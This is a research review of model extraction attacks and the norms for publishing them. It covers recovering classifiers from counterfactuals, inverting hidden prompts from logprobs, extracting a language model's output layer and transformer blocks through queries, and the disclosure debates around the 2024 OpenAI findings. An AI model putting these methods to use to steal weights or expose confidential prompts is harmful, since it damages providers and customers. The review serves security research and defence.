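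Otto, Kurtz and colleagues prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear classifier with any number of features, as long as the distance measure is differentiable. One may not be enough if the service measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in each feature. In the example, the nearest approved point is then (0, 6.25), because a unit of y counts for more than a unit of x. The applicant learns how far y alone would have to rise and that the weight of x is no larger than the weight of y, but not what the weight of x is. With this kind of distance, the proof needs one more counterfactual than there are features, or 101 for a model with 100 features.

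Some services return robust counterfactuals, which remain valid if the applicant misses the target slightly. These don't reveal the boundary itself, so the attacker also needs ordinary predictions. One robust counterfactual and one prediction are enough if the distance function is differentiable; otherwise the attacker needs twice as many queries in total as with ordinary counterfactuals.

These results assume that the service always finds the exact nearest point and accepts any real numbers as inputs. They cover only linear models, which are the easiest to explain and also the easiest to extract. But Otto and colleagues point out that banks and other regulated businesses often use linear models because people can interpret them.

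Decision trees are another interpretable kind of model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives algorithms that use counterfactuals to reconstruct trees, and models that combine many trees, with provably perfect fidelity. The practical threat is less clear, because Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CUTPURSE* that the attacker must be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a region it chooses, which real services rarely allow.

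For neural networks, the review by Oksuz and colleagues describes only approximate copies. In one study, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to train copies of models that predict income from census data. After 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals about 93% of the time, even though the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own.

### Feature rankings

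Many explanation tools report how features affected a prediction, rather than returning gradients or counterfactuals. SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. LIME sorts each feature's values into bins, fits a simple model to the target model's behaviour near the input, and reports which bins mattered. An attack called Autolycus used both tools to choose its next queries, and it copied several kinds of simple model well.

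Magara and colleagues examined whether the explanations were responsible for the gains. They tested the feature ranking and the edges of LIME's bins separately, on six datasets and five model families. Choosing features by rank was not systematically better than choosing them at random, but using the bin edges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points for models with continuous features.

By default, LIME places its bin edges at the quartiles of some background data. The edges therefore describe the data rather than the model, and an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. When Magara and colleagues did this, they obtained similar gains without requesting any explanations. A fuller attack built on the same idea achieved fidelity 7.0 points higher than Autolycus with LIME's bin edges and 16.3 points higher than Autolycus without them. In this case, the explanation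 appeared to leak information about the model only because earlier experiments had not given the attacker a fair alternative.

The finding applies to two tools at their default settings on tabular data, and to an attacker who has realistic inputs, sees the predicted probabilities and knows the model's family. It does not extend to gradients, which contain information about the model that no background data can supply, and it leaves the question open for image classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues single out one study with a fairly clean comparison, which trained copies either on predictions alone or on predictions and explanations together. The explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points for handwritten digits and 9.25 points for CIFAR-10. Many other studies add explanations and change the attacker's method at the same time, so their results do not show how much the explanations contributed.

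### From the weights to the input

An explanation combines information about the model with information about the input, and can expose either. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value. Suppose the average is 10 and a customer's score is 6. If the customer knows their own value is 12, they can calculate that the weight is 3. Someone else who knows the weight is 3 and obtains the customer's report can calculate that the customer's value is 12.

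Hiroaki Kikuchi and a colleague proved that, for a linear model with exact scores, this second calculation recovers every feature exactly. Other researchers approximately reconstructed inputs from explanations produced with tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Oksuz and colleagues stress that a customer's data can be reconstructed even if the model never saw it in training. A stolen report is therefore a privacy breach, even if it reveals no weights.

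The same distinction applies to a language model's logits. *What do your logits know?*, a paper from a team at Apple, examines what logits contain in three models that take both pictures and text (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B). The researchers showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then tried to work out other facts about the picture from the logits behind the answer.

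Their main tests used computer-generated scenes containing three to ten simple objects, so they knew the colour, size, material and position of everything in view. They trained linear probes on the following:

- the model's hidden states
- the scores for "yes" and "no" that a tuned lens produced at every layer
- the model's final logits, from just two up to several hundred

A tuned lens is a set of learned conversions, one for each layer, that estimates what the model's logits would be if it stopped at that layer. A researcher needs the model's hidden states to use one, while grey-box access is enough to get the final logits.

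Results for Qwen3-VL-8B were typical. The first two columns give the share of correct answers, averaged so that each colour or size counts equally, and the last gives the average error in the number of other objects.

| What the probe used | Target's colour | Target's size | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
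| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top logits, two per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Top logits, 15 per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Only 20 logits visible for each answer | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The top two logits contained little beyond the answer and how badly noise had degraded the picture. The fifth row uses as many numbers as the tuned lens (66 to 82, depending on the model), and the results are about as good. An outsider who could see that many final logits would therefore learn roughly as much about the picture as a researcher who applied a tuned lens to the hidden states.

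The colour scores overstate the leak, because the question often names the target's colour and a probe might be detecting that. The researchers therefore looked separately at properties the question did not mention. Probes still predicted these well from a few dozen logits, though less accurately than the mentioned properties. The count of other objects is cleaner evidence, since no question asked about them.

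Most of the probes also had an advantage that a customer would not have, because they used the scores of a fixed set of tokens, including tokens that did not rank near the top for the picture in question. The last row of the table simulates an API that returns only the 20 highest scores for each answer. Accuracy there was much lower but still above the baseline. The probes beat chance with 100 training examples, and more data stopped helping much after about 5,000.

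It is less surprising that hundreds of logits contain so much, because enough logits determine the final hidden state, which contains far more information than a one-word answer needs. The probes recovered facts about the picture but no part of the model's weights. Users usually know what is in the pictures they upload, so the leak matters mainly when someone else can see the logits.

The most practical case is recovering hidden prompts, the confidential instructions that many companies put in front of whatever a customer types. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from logprobs. Earlier work used the scores for only the first token of the answer. This method uses the scores for a series of tokens, because some parts of the prompt may not affect the answer until later. It recovered 51% of test prompts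 to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On a set of programming requests unlike its training data, the figures were 60% and 17%. In a setting where it recovered 45% of prompts from Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 33% from the newer Llama 3. Recovering a prompt exposes confidential text but reveals nothing about the model's weights.

### A table of prompts and continuations

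Logits can also reveal how a model behaves in general, rather than on a particular input. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, by Noah Golowich, Allen Liu (who also devised the algorithm for feature directions) and Abhishek Shetty, studies this using a very large table. Each row is for a prompt, and each column is for a possible continuation paired with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the prompt and then the continuation.

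The table's rank is the smallest number of prompts whose rows can be combined in weighted sums to produce every other row. If the rank is low, each prompt's row is a weighted sum of the rows of a few basic prompts, with the same weights for every continuation.

The shape of the output layer does not guarantee a low rank across the whole table. In a model with a hidden dimension of two, the columns for any single continuation have rank at most two. But the columns for ten continuations, placed side by side, can have rank 20, because each continuation may combine the prompts differently. A low rank across the whole table would therefore come from what the network has learned.

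*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* measured parts of this table for several open models, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. The tables were approximately low-rank, in the sense that their singular values fell steadily. For OLMo-7B, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank can approximate the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows, whereas below 0.5 the necessary rank grows with the table. Most trained models were slightly above this threshold, while an untrained OLMo-1B was well below it, at 0.374. The low-rank structure appeared early in training.

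However, an exponent only slightly above the threshold implies only a weak form of low rank. If an exponent of 0.536 held for a table of unlimited size, an approximation would need about 9,000 dimensions to capture half of the sum of the table's squared entries, and more than 10¹³ to capture 90%. The approximation is more useful than these figures suggest, because small errors in the logits often have little effect on the predicted probabilities. The approximate predictions also moved steadily closer to the true ones as the rank increased.

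The relationships between prompts were surprisingly stable. When Golowich, Liu and Shetty shuffled the tokens of the continuations into nonsense, many of the same weighted sums still held. Different models also shared many of them. The structure therefore seems to depend partly on language itself, which makes it interesting for interpretability. But nobody has yet shown that its directions correspond to features a person would recognize.

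### Learning a copy from logits

If the table has exactly rank d, the model is equivalent to a much simpler one that keeps a list of d numbers. For each new token, the simpler model multiplies the list by a matrix that depends on the token, then multiplies the result by another matrix to get the next logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies whether an outsider who can query the model for complete logits could learn a copy of it.

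An algorithm that queries a model can provably learn a copy of it in polynomial time, even if the table of the model's outputs is only approximately low-rank. The copy assigns whole texts probabilities close to the original's. As with Liu's feature directions, the algorithm must be able to choose its queries. A model of rank two can contain the noisy parity problem, so researchers believe that no efficient algorithm could learn all such models from random text.

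The first of the proof's two difficulties is that each row of the table has too many entries to examine, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm therefore starts with a small set of continuations and builds a provisional copy. It then tests the copy on new text and adds any continuation that the copy gets wrong. Each failure reveals a direction that the earlier continuations missed. There are only d directions, so this can happen only about d times for each position in the text.

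The second difficulty is that errors can multiply with each token. If the copy updated its mixture of basic prompts one step at a time, the weights in the mixture could grow exponentially over a long text. The algorithm instead solves for the mixtures at all positions together and requires every weight to stay small.

The theorem requires a much better approximation than real models seem to provide. The average error at rank d must be at most 1/d^C, for some sufficiently large constant C. Even if C were only 1, doubling the rank would have to halve the error. When Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo2-1B, the error also fell roughly as a power of the rank, but only as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank, and going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces it by only 37%.

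Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-weight model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as "he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Ordinary distillation has no comparable guarantee but works on far larger models.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proved an earlier theorem that assumes less access. The learner chooses the beginning of a text and receives only a random continuation, with no scores. It can still efficiently copy any model whose table of *probabilities* has low rank. This includes every hidden Markov model, a classic kind of language model that moves at random between a limited number of hidden states and emits a token from each. Earlier proofs covered only models that met an extra condition.

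A customer with text-only access can already collect such continuations, so Liu and Moitra's result would be alarming if it applied to current models. But hidden Markov models are too simple to write meaningful text, and the evidence from modern models concerns logits, not probabilities. The method does not transfer easily from probabilities to logits because very unlikely tokens can still matter. A token with a probability of one in a trillion will practically never appear in a sample, but its logit is still in the table, and a weighted sum of rows can turn it into a likely token.

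Both theorems produce a model that behaves like the original, but neither recovers the original's weights, even though the earlier paper's title refers to stealing. The copy in the later paper stores example prompts, continuations and their logits, and combines them to generate each token.

### Hosted activations and steering

Some services give researchers the hidden states themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their internal values over the internet. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors browse the features that sparse autoencoders have found in open models and use them to steer a model's answers. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state to make the model express that feature more or less strongly. The company Goodfire launched a commercial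 API for steering Meta's Llama models in December 2024.

These services mainly save researchers the cost of running the models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so there is no need to extract them. The risk would arise if a company offered the same access to a model whose weights it keeps secret.

There is little direct evidence about that risk. None of the 25 attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed targeted a language model through its hidden states, and they describe explanation interfaces for language models as sparsely covered. Their survey was about attacks that use explanations, so it may have missed measurements of hosted activations. The closest experiment is probably Hasan and Vassilev's, on the feed-forward networks of small vision transformers.

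Full access to activations would probably reveal much more about a model's weights than logits do. Many steps inside a transformer multiply a vector by a matrix, and d linearly independent inputs and their outputs determine a matrix with d columns. If a service returned the exact inputs and outputs of such a step, its users could calculate the matrix. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe therefore protects the weights only if the provider limits which numbers leave its servers.

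Steering gives more restricted access than raw activations do. It is a form of representation-space access because the user changes a hidden state directly, but the user may be able to choose only from a menu of features and see only the resulting text. A service could also return the names and strengths of the active features without the underlying vectors. Both options release far fewer numbers about the weights than raw activations do, but the attacks in the review do not measure how much protection that gives.

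## What the two kinds of method share and where they differ

Researchers with different aims developed the query methods described so far, and four newer methods belong with them. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) extended the extraction of ReLU networks to at least eight layers, where earlier attacks on networks of similar width had barely reached three. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovered gated feed-forward networks from open language models. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) showed how to recover attention with several heads.

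| Method | Recovers | Access it assumes | What stays ambiguous | Largest system tested | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Feature directions and a copy of the function | Chosen vectors in, one slightly inaccurate number out | Signs, linear features, exact responses | None | Learning theory for interpretability |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Weights of ReLU networks | Real-valued inputs, raw outputs | Order and scale of units | Eight or more layers, trained on small pictures | Attack |
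| Ito and colleagues | Weights of ReLU networks | Real-valued inputs, predicted class only | Order and scale of units, scale of the logits | Six hidden layers of 16 units | Attack |
| Hasan and Vassilev | Directions of one block's hidden units | Chosen vectors into the block, its full output | Order, sign and length | 128-unit blocks in small vision transformers | Attack |
| Shi and Fu | Weights of one gated block | Chosen vectors into the block, its full output | Order of units, one scale factor per unit | A block of Gemma 3 1B with 24 million weights | Attack |
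| Kim and Kim; Wang and colleagues | Merged weights of attention heads | Sequences of chosen vectors in, numbers out | Order of heads, heads that attend identically | Six heads, vectors of 8 entries (Wang) | Learning theory (Kim); attack (Wang) |
| Carlini and colleagues | Output layer | Text in, logprobs out, logit bias | An invertible matrix | OpenAI's babbage; LLaMA 65B among open models | Attack |
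| Golowich and colleagues | A copy of the behaviour | Text in, logits out | All the weights | An 8-million-weight story model | Learning theory |

Only the methods in the last two rows of the table take text as input, which is all an ordinary customer can send to a language model. One of them recovers a single layer, and the other recovers no weights. Every method that recovers hidden layers needs real-valued inputs, and to recover part of a transformer, it must feed those inputs directly into that part. Liu's algorithm is the only one in the table designed with interpretability in mind and the only one without any experiments.

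### Where features and weights coincide

Liu's formula is as exact for the ungated feed-forward networks inside transformers as it is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The feature directions of such a feed-forward network are the rows of its first weight matrix, scaled to length 1. For example, a hidden unit that computes GELU(3x + 4y − 5) has the incoming weights (3, 4), and dividing them by their length, 5, gives the feature direction (0.6, 0.8).

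Hasan and Vassilev aim to extract these same rows and call the full set a "direction dictionary". Interpretability researchers also use "dictionary" for the directions a sparse autoencoder learns.

The two fields also rely on the same kind of identifiability result. Superposition had seemed to make features impossible to identify even in principle, and Liu calls the proof that nonlinear features are identifiable "a new reason for optimism". Hasan and Vassilev prove a more limited identifiability result and conclude that the interface leaks part of the model's parameters.

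Attention is an even clearer case. In August 2026, Kim and Kim published on the same problem as Wang and colleagues, Kim and Kim treating it as learning theory and Wang and colleagues as cryptanalysis. A month later, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) adapted Kim and Kim's identifiability proof for weight-space learning, in which one model takes another model's weights as its input. All three papers build on work on single attention heads by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who had already drawn the link.

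### Why the overlap matters little in practice

Interpretability researchers usually have the weights already, so in the GELU example they can divide each row by its length and don't need a query algorithm. Liu's algorithm is useful only when the additive form is hidden inside a larger piece of the network or the owner withholds the weights, and neither is true of most interpretability research.

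Recovering the directions also leaves much of a layer unknown. Each feed-forward network that Hasan and Vassilev attacked has 16,576 weights. The directions determine 8,064 numbers, just under half, and Hasan and Vassilev had to fit the lengths, the biases and the whole second matrix separately. The resulting replacement networks rarely changed the classifier's answer, but their hidden units matched the originals less well, with average correlations of 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU. Liu's algorithm avoids this problem if the network meets the algorithm's conditions, because it then returns a copy of the function along with the directions.

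Outside the special case of a single feed-forward network, a learned feature may not match any row of any weight matrix. In the earlier example, the row for the unit that detects French text about a dog is the sum of the "French" and "dog" feature directions and matches neither. A sparse autoencoder that correctly found both features would not have found that row, and a thief who learned both directions would still not know which units combine them or how strongly.

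Extracting weights also takes many queries. Shi and Fu used up to 28.5 million on one block of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, and recovered only an eighth of that block's outputs. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per query, these would take between three and 33 days. Distillation works with any architecture and needs only the text that the provider already sells, so someone who wants a model that does the same job has little reason to want the weights.

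An attacker may want this particular model, for example to search its weights for inputs that fool it. Carlini and colleagues note that developers keep model details secret partly because models are easier to attack when more is known about them. The availability of cheap distillation would not deter such an attacker from trying to extract the weights, so the technical obstacles matter more.

### Five obstacles to extracting a language model

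In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not scale to commercial language models. These models take tokens as input, use activations other than ReLU, contain components such as attention and normalization, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision. Later research has removed some of these obstacles but made very little progress on others.

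**Token inputs.** Attacks on hidden layers shift an input by small, controlled amounts to find a crease or measure curvature, which is impossible with tokens. None of the later methods in the table recovers hidden-layer weights from tokens. The output-layer attack could use tokens because it needed the hidden states to vary but didn't need the attacker to control them. Shi and Fu say they neither produced a block's inputs from text nor inferred its outputs from the model's final answers, and they call the second step unsolved.

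**Activation functions** are largely no longer an obstacle to extraction. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recovered weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and several other activations. They assume that the activation is close to linear outside a narrow region. A unit's weights were easier to recover with some of these functions than with ReLU, and the attack could also identify an activation function unknown to the attacker.

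Gated networks, which many language models use, needed a separate method because each hidden unit computes a product, SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are the dot products of the input with two different weight vectors. Shi and Fu use a symmetry of SiLU that appears when the input is negated, which changes the sign of both g and u.

If g = 2 and u = 3, the unit returns 5.28 for the input and 0.72 for its reverse. Half the sum is 3, which equals gu/2, and half the difference is 2.28. If the first weight vector pointed the opposite way, g would be −2 and half the sum would be −3, but half the difference would still be 2.28. The difference therefore gives information about the size of the weights that does not depend on the vector's sign, and the sum determines that sign. A real block adds up thousands of units, so Shi and Fu first use curvature to find candidate directions.

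The tests covered six layers of Qwen3-0.6B in 64-bit arithmetic, using all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The copies' median error was below 0.001%, and 84% to 97% of the recovered weights in each matrix were within one rounding step of the stored value. For the Gemma block, recovered using all its inputs and outputs, the median error was 0.5%. The method works only on gated blocks without biases, and the attacker must know the block's dimensions and activation function.

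**Attention, normalization and residual connections.** Kim and Kim prove that the merged weights have only two ambiguities, the order of the heads and the one Bhattamishra and colleagues had found between heads with the same matrix W. To remove the second, one merges all heads that share a W, adds their vectors v, and drops any group whose vectors sum to zero. The outputs determine everything that remains, and sequences of three vectors are enough to tell apart any two models that differ. This result covers the cases between the special ones that Bhattamishra and colleagues had settled.

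Kim and Kim's algorithm needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads and vectors of d entries. That is 1,525 queries for a model the size of the one Wang and colleagues extracted, and about 2 billion for 32 heads and 4,096 entries. Wang and colleagues recovered their small model's weights to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Kim and Kim's main theorem assumes exact outputs. Small errors in the outputs cause errors in the weights that are at most proportional to them, but a two-head example shows that no single constant works for every model.

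Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, don't hinder someone who queries the block directly, because that person knows the input and can subtract it. Normalization is harder to handle because it has its own curvature. Hasan and Vassilev avoid it by assuming that the chosen vectors enter after the normalization step. Kim and Kim can reconstruct a whole transformer only if it has one layer and meets extra conditions. According to Shi and Fu, the main open step towards a complete attack is a procedure that handles attention, residual connections and earlier blocks from final outputs alone.

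**Size.** The methods now work on quite large single layers, such as the output layer of LLaMA 65B, with 262 million weights, and Shi and Fu's Gemma block, with about 24 million. Depth is harder because the attacks on ReLU networks work through the layers in order, and noise from deeper layers disturbs the measurements. The eight layers that Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues report came from networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs. They also point out that the 2023 sign-finding method, tested on a network with 1.2 million weights, assumes the weights are already known except for their signs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which tries to extract weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, judges the polynomial-time query attacks inapplicable to its own convolutional networks, which are larger, are not limited to layers that get narrower, and use 16-bit arithmetic.

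Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) acknowledge in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that their main result required 64-bit arithmetic and fully precise inputs and outputs. Later experiments show that lower precision greatly weakens extraction attacks but doesn't always prevent recovery. When Hasan and Vassilev rounded a block's outputs to four decimal places, the average alignment of the recovered directions fell to 0.33. It returned to 0.92 once they adapted the attack to the rounding.

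Shi and Fu also ran a Qwen block in a 16-bit format. The median error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. Most of the recovered directions were still almost perfect, but the worst was nearly perpendicular to the true one. This run used only 192 of the 1,024 inputs, so its results are not directly comparable with the 64-bit results.

An attacker sometimes needs no numerical outputs. Ito and colleagues needed only labels, though their networks were just 16 units wide. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can approximately recover a language model's output layer from the order in which it ranks its tokens, without any scores. An API can prevent this by returning only a short list of top-ranked tokens.

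### How far a feature algorithm helps an attacker

A published query algorithm for features is of almost no use today to someone attacking a commercial language model. Liu's theorem does not cover gated units, which respond to the product of two projections, or attention. Its proof also requires outputs far more precise than computers normally produce. Most importantly, the algorithm has to place chosen vectors in a known representation space, which a text-only API does not allow.

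The judgement depends mostly on that last assumption. Since 2024, researchers have extended extraction to smooth activations, gated blocks and multi-head attention, so a judgement based on the activation function or the number of attention heads would already be out of date. They have also made some progress with depth and rounding. But the papers that extended extraction to parts of transformers all assume that the attacker can feed in vectors directly.

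If a provider let outsiders send vectors into a block and read the results, its weights would be at real risk. Liu's algorithm would add little to that risk, because it is untested and Shi and Fu's attack has already worked on isolated blocks of real language models. The assessment would change much more if someone found a way to work out a block's responses from a model's final outputs.

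## Publishing interpretability tools and extraction results

A provider can control who sends vectors into its model, but not what researchers publish about models in general. How much a publication helps someone who wants a company's weights depends on what access to a model it requires. Some tools require the weights, some algorithms require only queries, and a few online services show the internals of a model that users can't download.

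### What a release gives someone without the weights

Most interpretability releases are for people who already have the weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which anyone can download and which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart for that model's chat version.

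Circuit tracers have the same requirement. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that draws attribution graphs, which partially show the steps a model took to reach an output. The nodes include features, and the edges estimate how strongly one node affected another on a particular prompt. The library works on open-weights models. The examples in its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models with one or two billion weights, and the main tutorial runs on free hardware. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* later announced a version that supports transcoders spanning several layers, along with open ones for Llama 3.2 1B.

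Someone with only API access to a closed model can't use these interpretability tools on it, because the API doesn't return hidden states. A sparse autoencoder's directions are also specific to the model it came from, since two models may encode "is written in French" along unrelated directions. Tools sometimes carry over between closely related models, and one of the circuit-tracing examples applies transcoders from the base version of Gemma 2 to the chat version. A suite for an open model might therefore work on a private product a company built from it, but only for someone who can already see the product's hidden states.

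A transcoder imitates the computation of a layer, so a company that published transcoders for its own closed model would be publishing approximate copies of the model's layers. Gemma Scope 2 doesn't raise this problem because Google had already released Gemma's weights.

Readers can apply query algorithms to someone else's model, but a customer who can send only text cannot use those of Liu and Bhattamishra and colleagues. *Diff Mining* works through some APIs but recovers no weights. Of the methods that do recover weights, only output-layer extraction has worked through a commercial language model's API.

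Few services expose the internals of closed models. Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Fabric mostly host open ones. A possible exception is an online viewer described in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings*. According to the post, visitors could explore Haiku, whose weights Anthropic keeps secret, as well as Gemma. This is one user's description, and it doesn't make clear whether visitors could enter their own prompts.

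A gallery of finished graphs contains some numbers that depend on the weights, but visitors can't choose what to measure. A service that accepts any input and returns raw activations would reveal far more. In both cases, the provider can see who is using the service and restrict it later, whereas nobody can withdraw a published algorithm.

### How two teams disclosed the same weakness

The 2024 work on OpenAI's models is the best test of publication norms so far, because two teams found the same weakness at about the same time and handled it differently.

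Carlini and colleagues followed the usual practice in computer security of warning the owner of a vulnerable system before telling the public. They were well placed to do so, since nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, and they warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, including Google, whose PaLM-2 model was exposed. They also shared the work with several other popular services that this attack did not affect, because a variant might.

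OpenAI helped Carlini and colleagues check their results. The team then deleted all the data from the attack and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models. They say they worked with the affected companies to put mitigations in place before the paper came out, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs.

They gave two main reasons for publishing. The vulnerability would exist whether or not they reported it, and malicious actors would probably find it too, because it was simple to identify. Documenting it early would also help people build later systems securely. After years of work on small networks, they wanted to show that model stealing was a practical concern for the largest deployed models, though they did not expect to steal an entire commercial model.

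Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California published their estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. The estimate was partly a guess and concerned a different version of the model, so it did not establish the figures that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. But it meant that OpenAI's request could not keep the subject out of public discussion.

Finlayson and colleagues wanted customers to be able to hold providers to account. A model's subspace identifies the model, so a customer who has found the subspace can check whether later outputs still fit it. If the outputs for the same prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. The test was sensitive enough that an output from one saved training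 stage of a small Pythia model fitted that stage's subspace but not those of the stages just before and after it.

The same check could catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model's identity. But the company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and that their findings did not require companies to change how they design APIs. They were probably right that the hidden dimension alone is of little use to a competitor.

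Their argument about complete sets of scores is weaker. Their method collects these with fewer requests, which helps with distillation and with reconstructing hidden prompts. They dismissed this because both threats were already known and the method only made them more efficient. But that gain in efficiency can be enough to make an impractical attack practical. By their own estimate, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the method would cut the number of requests for each complete set about thirtyfold, from about 25,000 to 800, after the initial requests needed to find the subspace.

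Carlini and colleagues coordinated with OpenAI and withheld two numbers from publication, but OpenAI confirmed their results, which Finlayson and colleagues didn't have. Requiring permission, however, gives companies a say in what outsiders may learn. Carlini and colleagues chose their five targets because these were the only production models they had permission to attack, and all five belonged to OpenAI. Advance notice makes sense for a team that wants a weakness fixed, but it would defeat the purpose of some audits, such as a customer checking whether a provider has quietly swapped models.

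### The debate about openness in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about whether to publish their work, mostly because of a danger other than parameter extraction. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more capable ones faster than it helped anyone make them safe. One of its authors explained in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that the H3 paper had helped prompt the discussion. That paper proposed a new language model architecture, which some people on Twitter saw as a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability research.

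Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published. They suggested publishing work widely unless it has a high potential to advance capabilities, in which case researchers should first share it with a few trusted people.

Many of the replies favoured more openness than that. One commenter pointed out that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a publication would speed up interpretability relatively more. The commenter accepted that a specific danger could justify withholding research, as it had for some work on nuclear fission, but thought it pointless for physicists to withhold ordinary results out of a vague worry that somebody might use them to build a bomb.

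Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of progress, because it was "all one tech tree". On this view, interpretability had been harmless only because it did not yet work well. James Payor, another participant, thought researchers overestimated the benefits of publishing and preferred that they share results within a small group.

One commenter quoted the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who expected interpretability to advance more as cars and software libraries have, with thousands of users complaining, correcting and adding small improvements. Secrecy would cut off most of that progress, though it might do little harm if a single insight could solve interpretability. 1a3orn was willing to see capabilities arrive six months earlier in exchange for tools that everyone used to inspect their models.

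Later evidence gives only limited support for caution about publishing. In the comment on H3, the author knew of no real advance in capabilities that had come from interpretability and lasted as models grew larger. But the author did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because so few advances last that the record is weak evidence about the next one, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

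In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues address misuse more directly, calling interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". For example, if researchers publish the mechanism a model uses to refuse dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model can write requests that don't trigger it. Methods for correcting a model's false beliefs can insert false beliefs just as easily.

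Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and leave out anything too dangerous to publish. They say that anyone who finds a failure in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details, and that developers should use several kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. But they do not think that dual use justifies restricting the field, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise be missed. They released a collection of code notebooks with the survey.

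Neither their examples of misuse nor the 2023 debate involved extracting weights, but the arguments still transfer fairly easily. 1a3orn's case for openness applies fully to sparse autoencoders and circuit tracers for open models, because keeping them secret would slow research without protecting anyone's weights. The advice to contact developers first suits a result like that of Carlini and colleagues, who had a working attack on particular products, but it is of little use to someone who proves a theorem that applies to no existing product, since there is nobody obvious to warn.

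In their impact statement, Bhattamishra and colleagues say that their work on attention uses a somewhat simplified setting and has no immediate implications. They expect the work to help people identify potential weaknesses in APIs and prevent model stealing.

### How well the arguments hold for extraction

There is unusually good evidence that others would have found the 2024 weakness anyway, because another team did. The timing wasn't much of a coincidence, since both teams could draw on earlier published work. Yang and colleagues had described the softmax bottleneck in 2018. In late 2023, John Morris and colleagues published a way to obtain a model's complete output probabilities from a restricted API, which they used to reconstruct hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues adapted this method a few months later. A rule requiring special care only for extraction papers would not have covered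 the 2018 and 2023 results, because neither was about weights.

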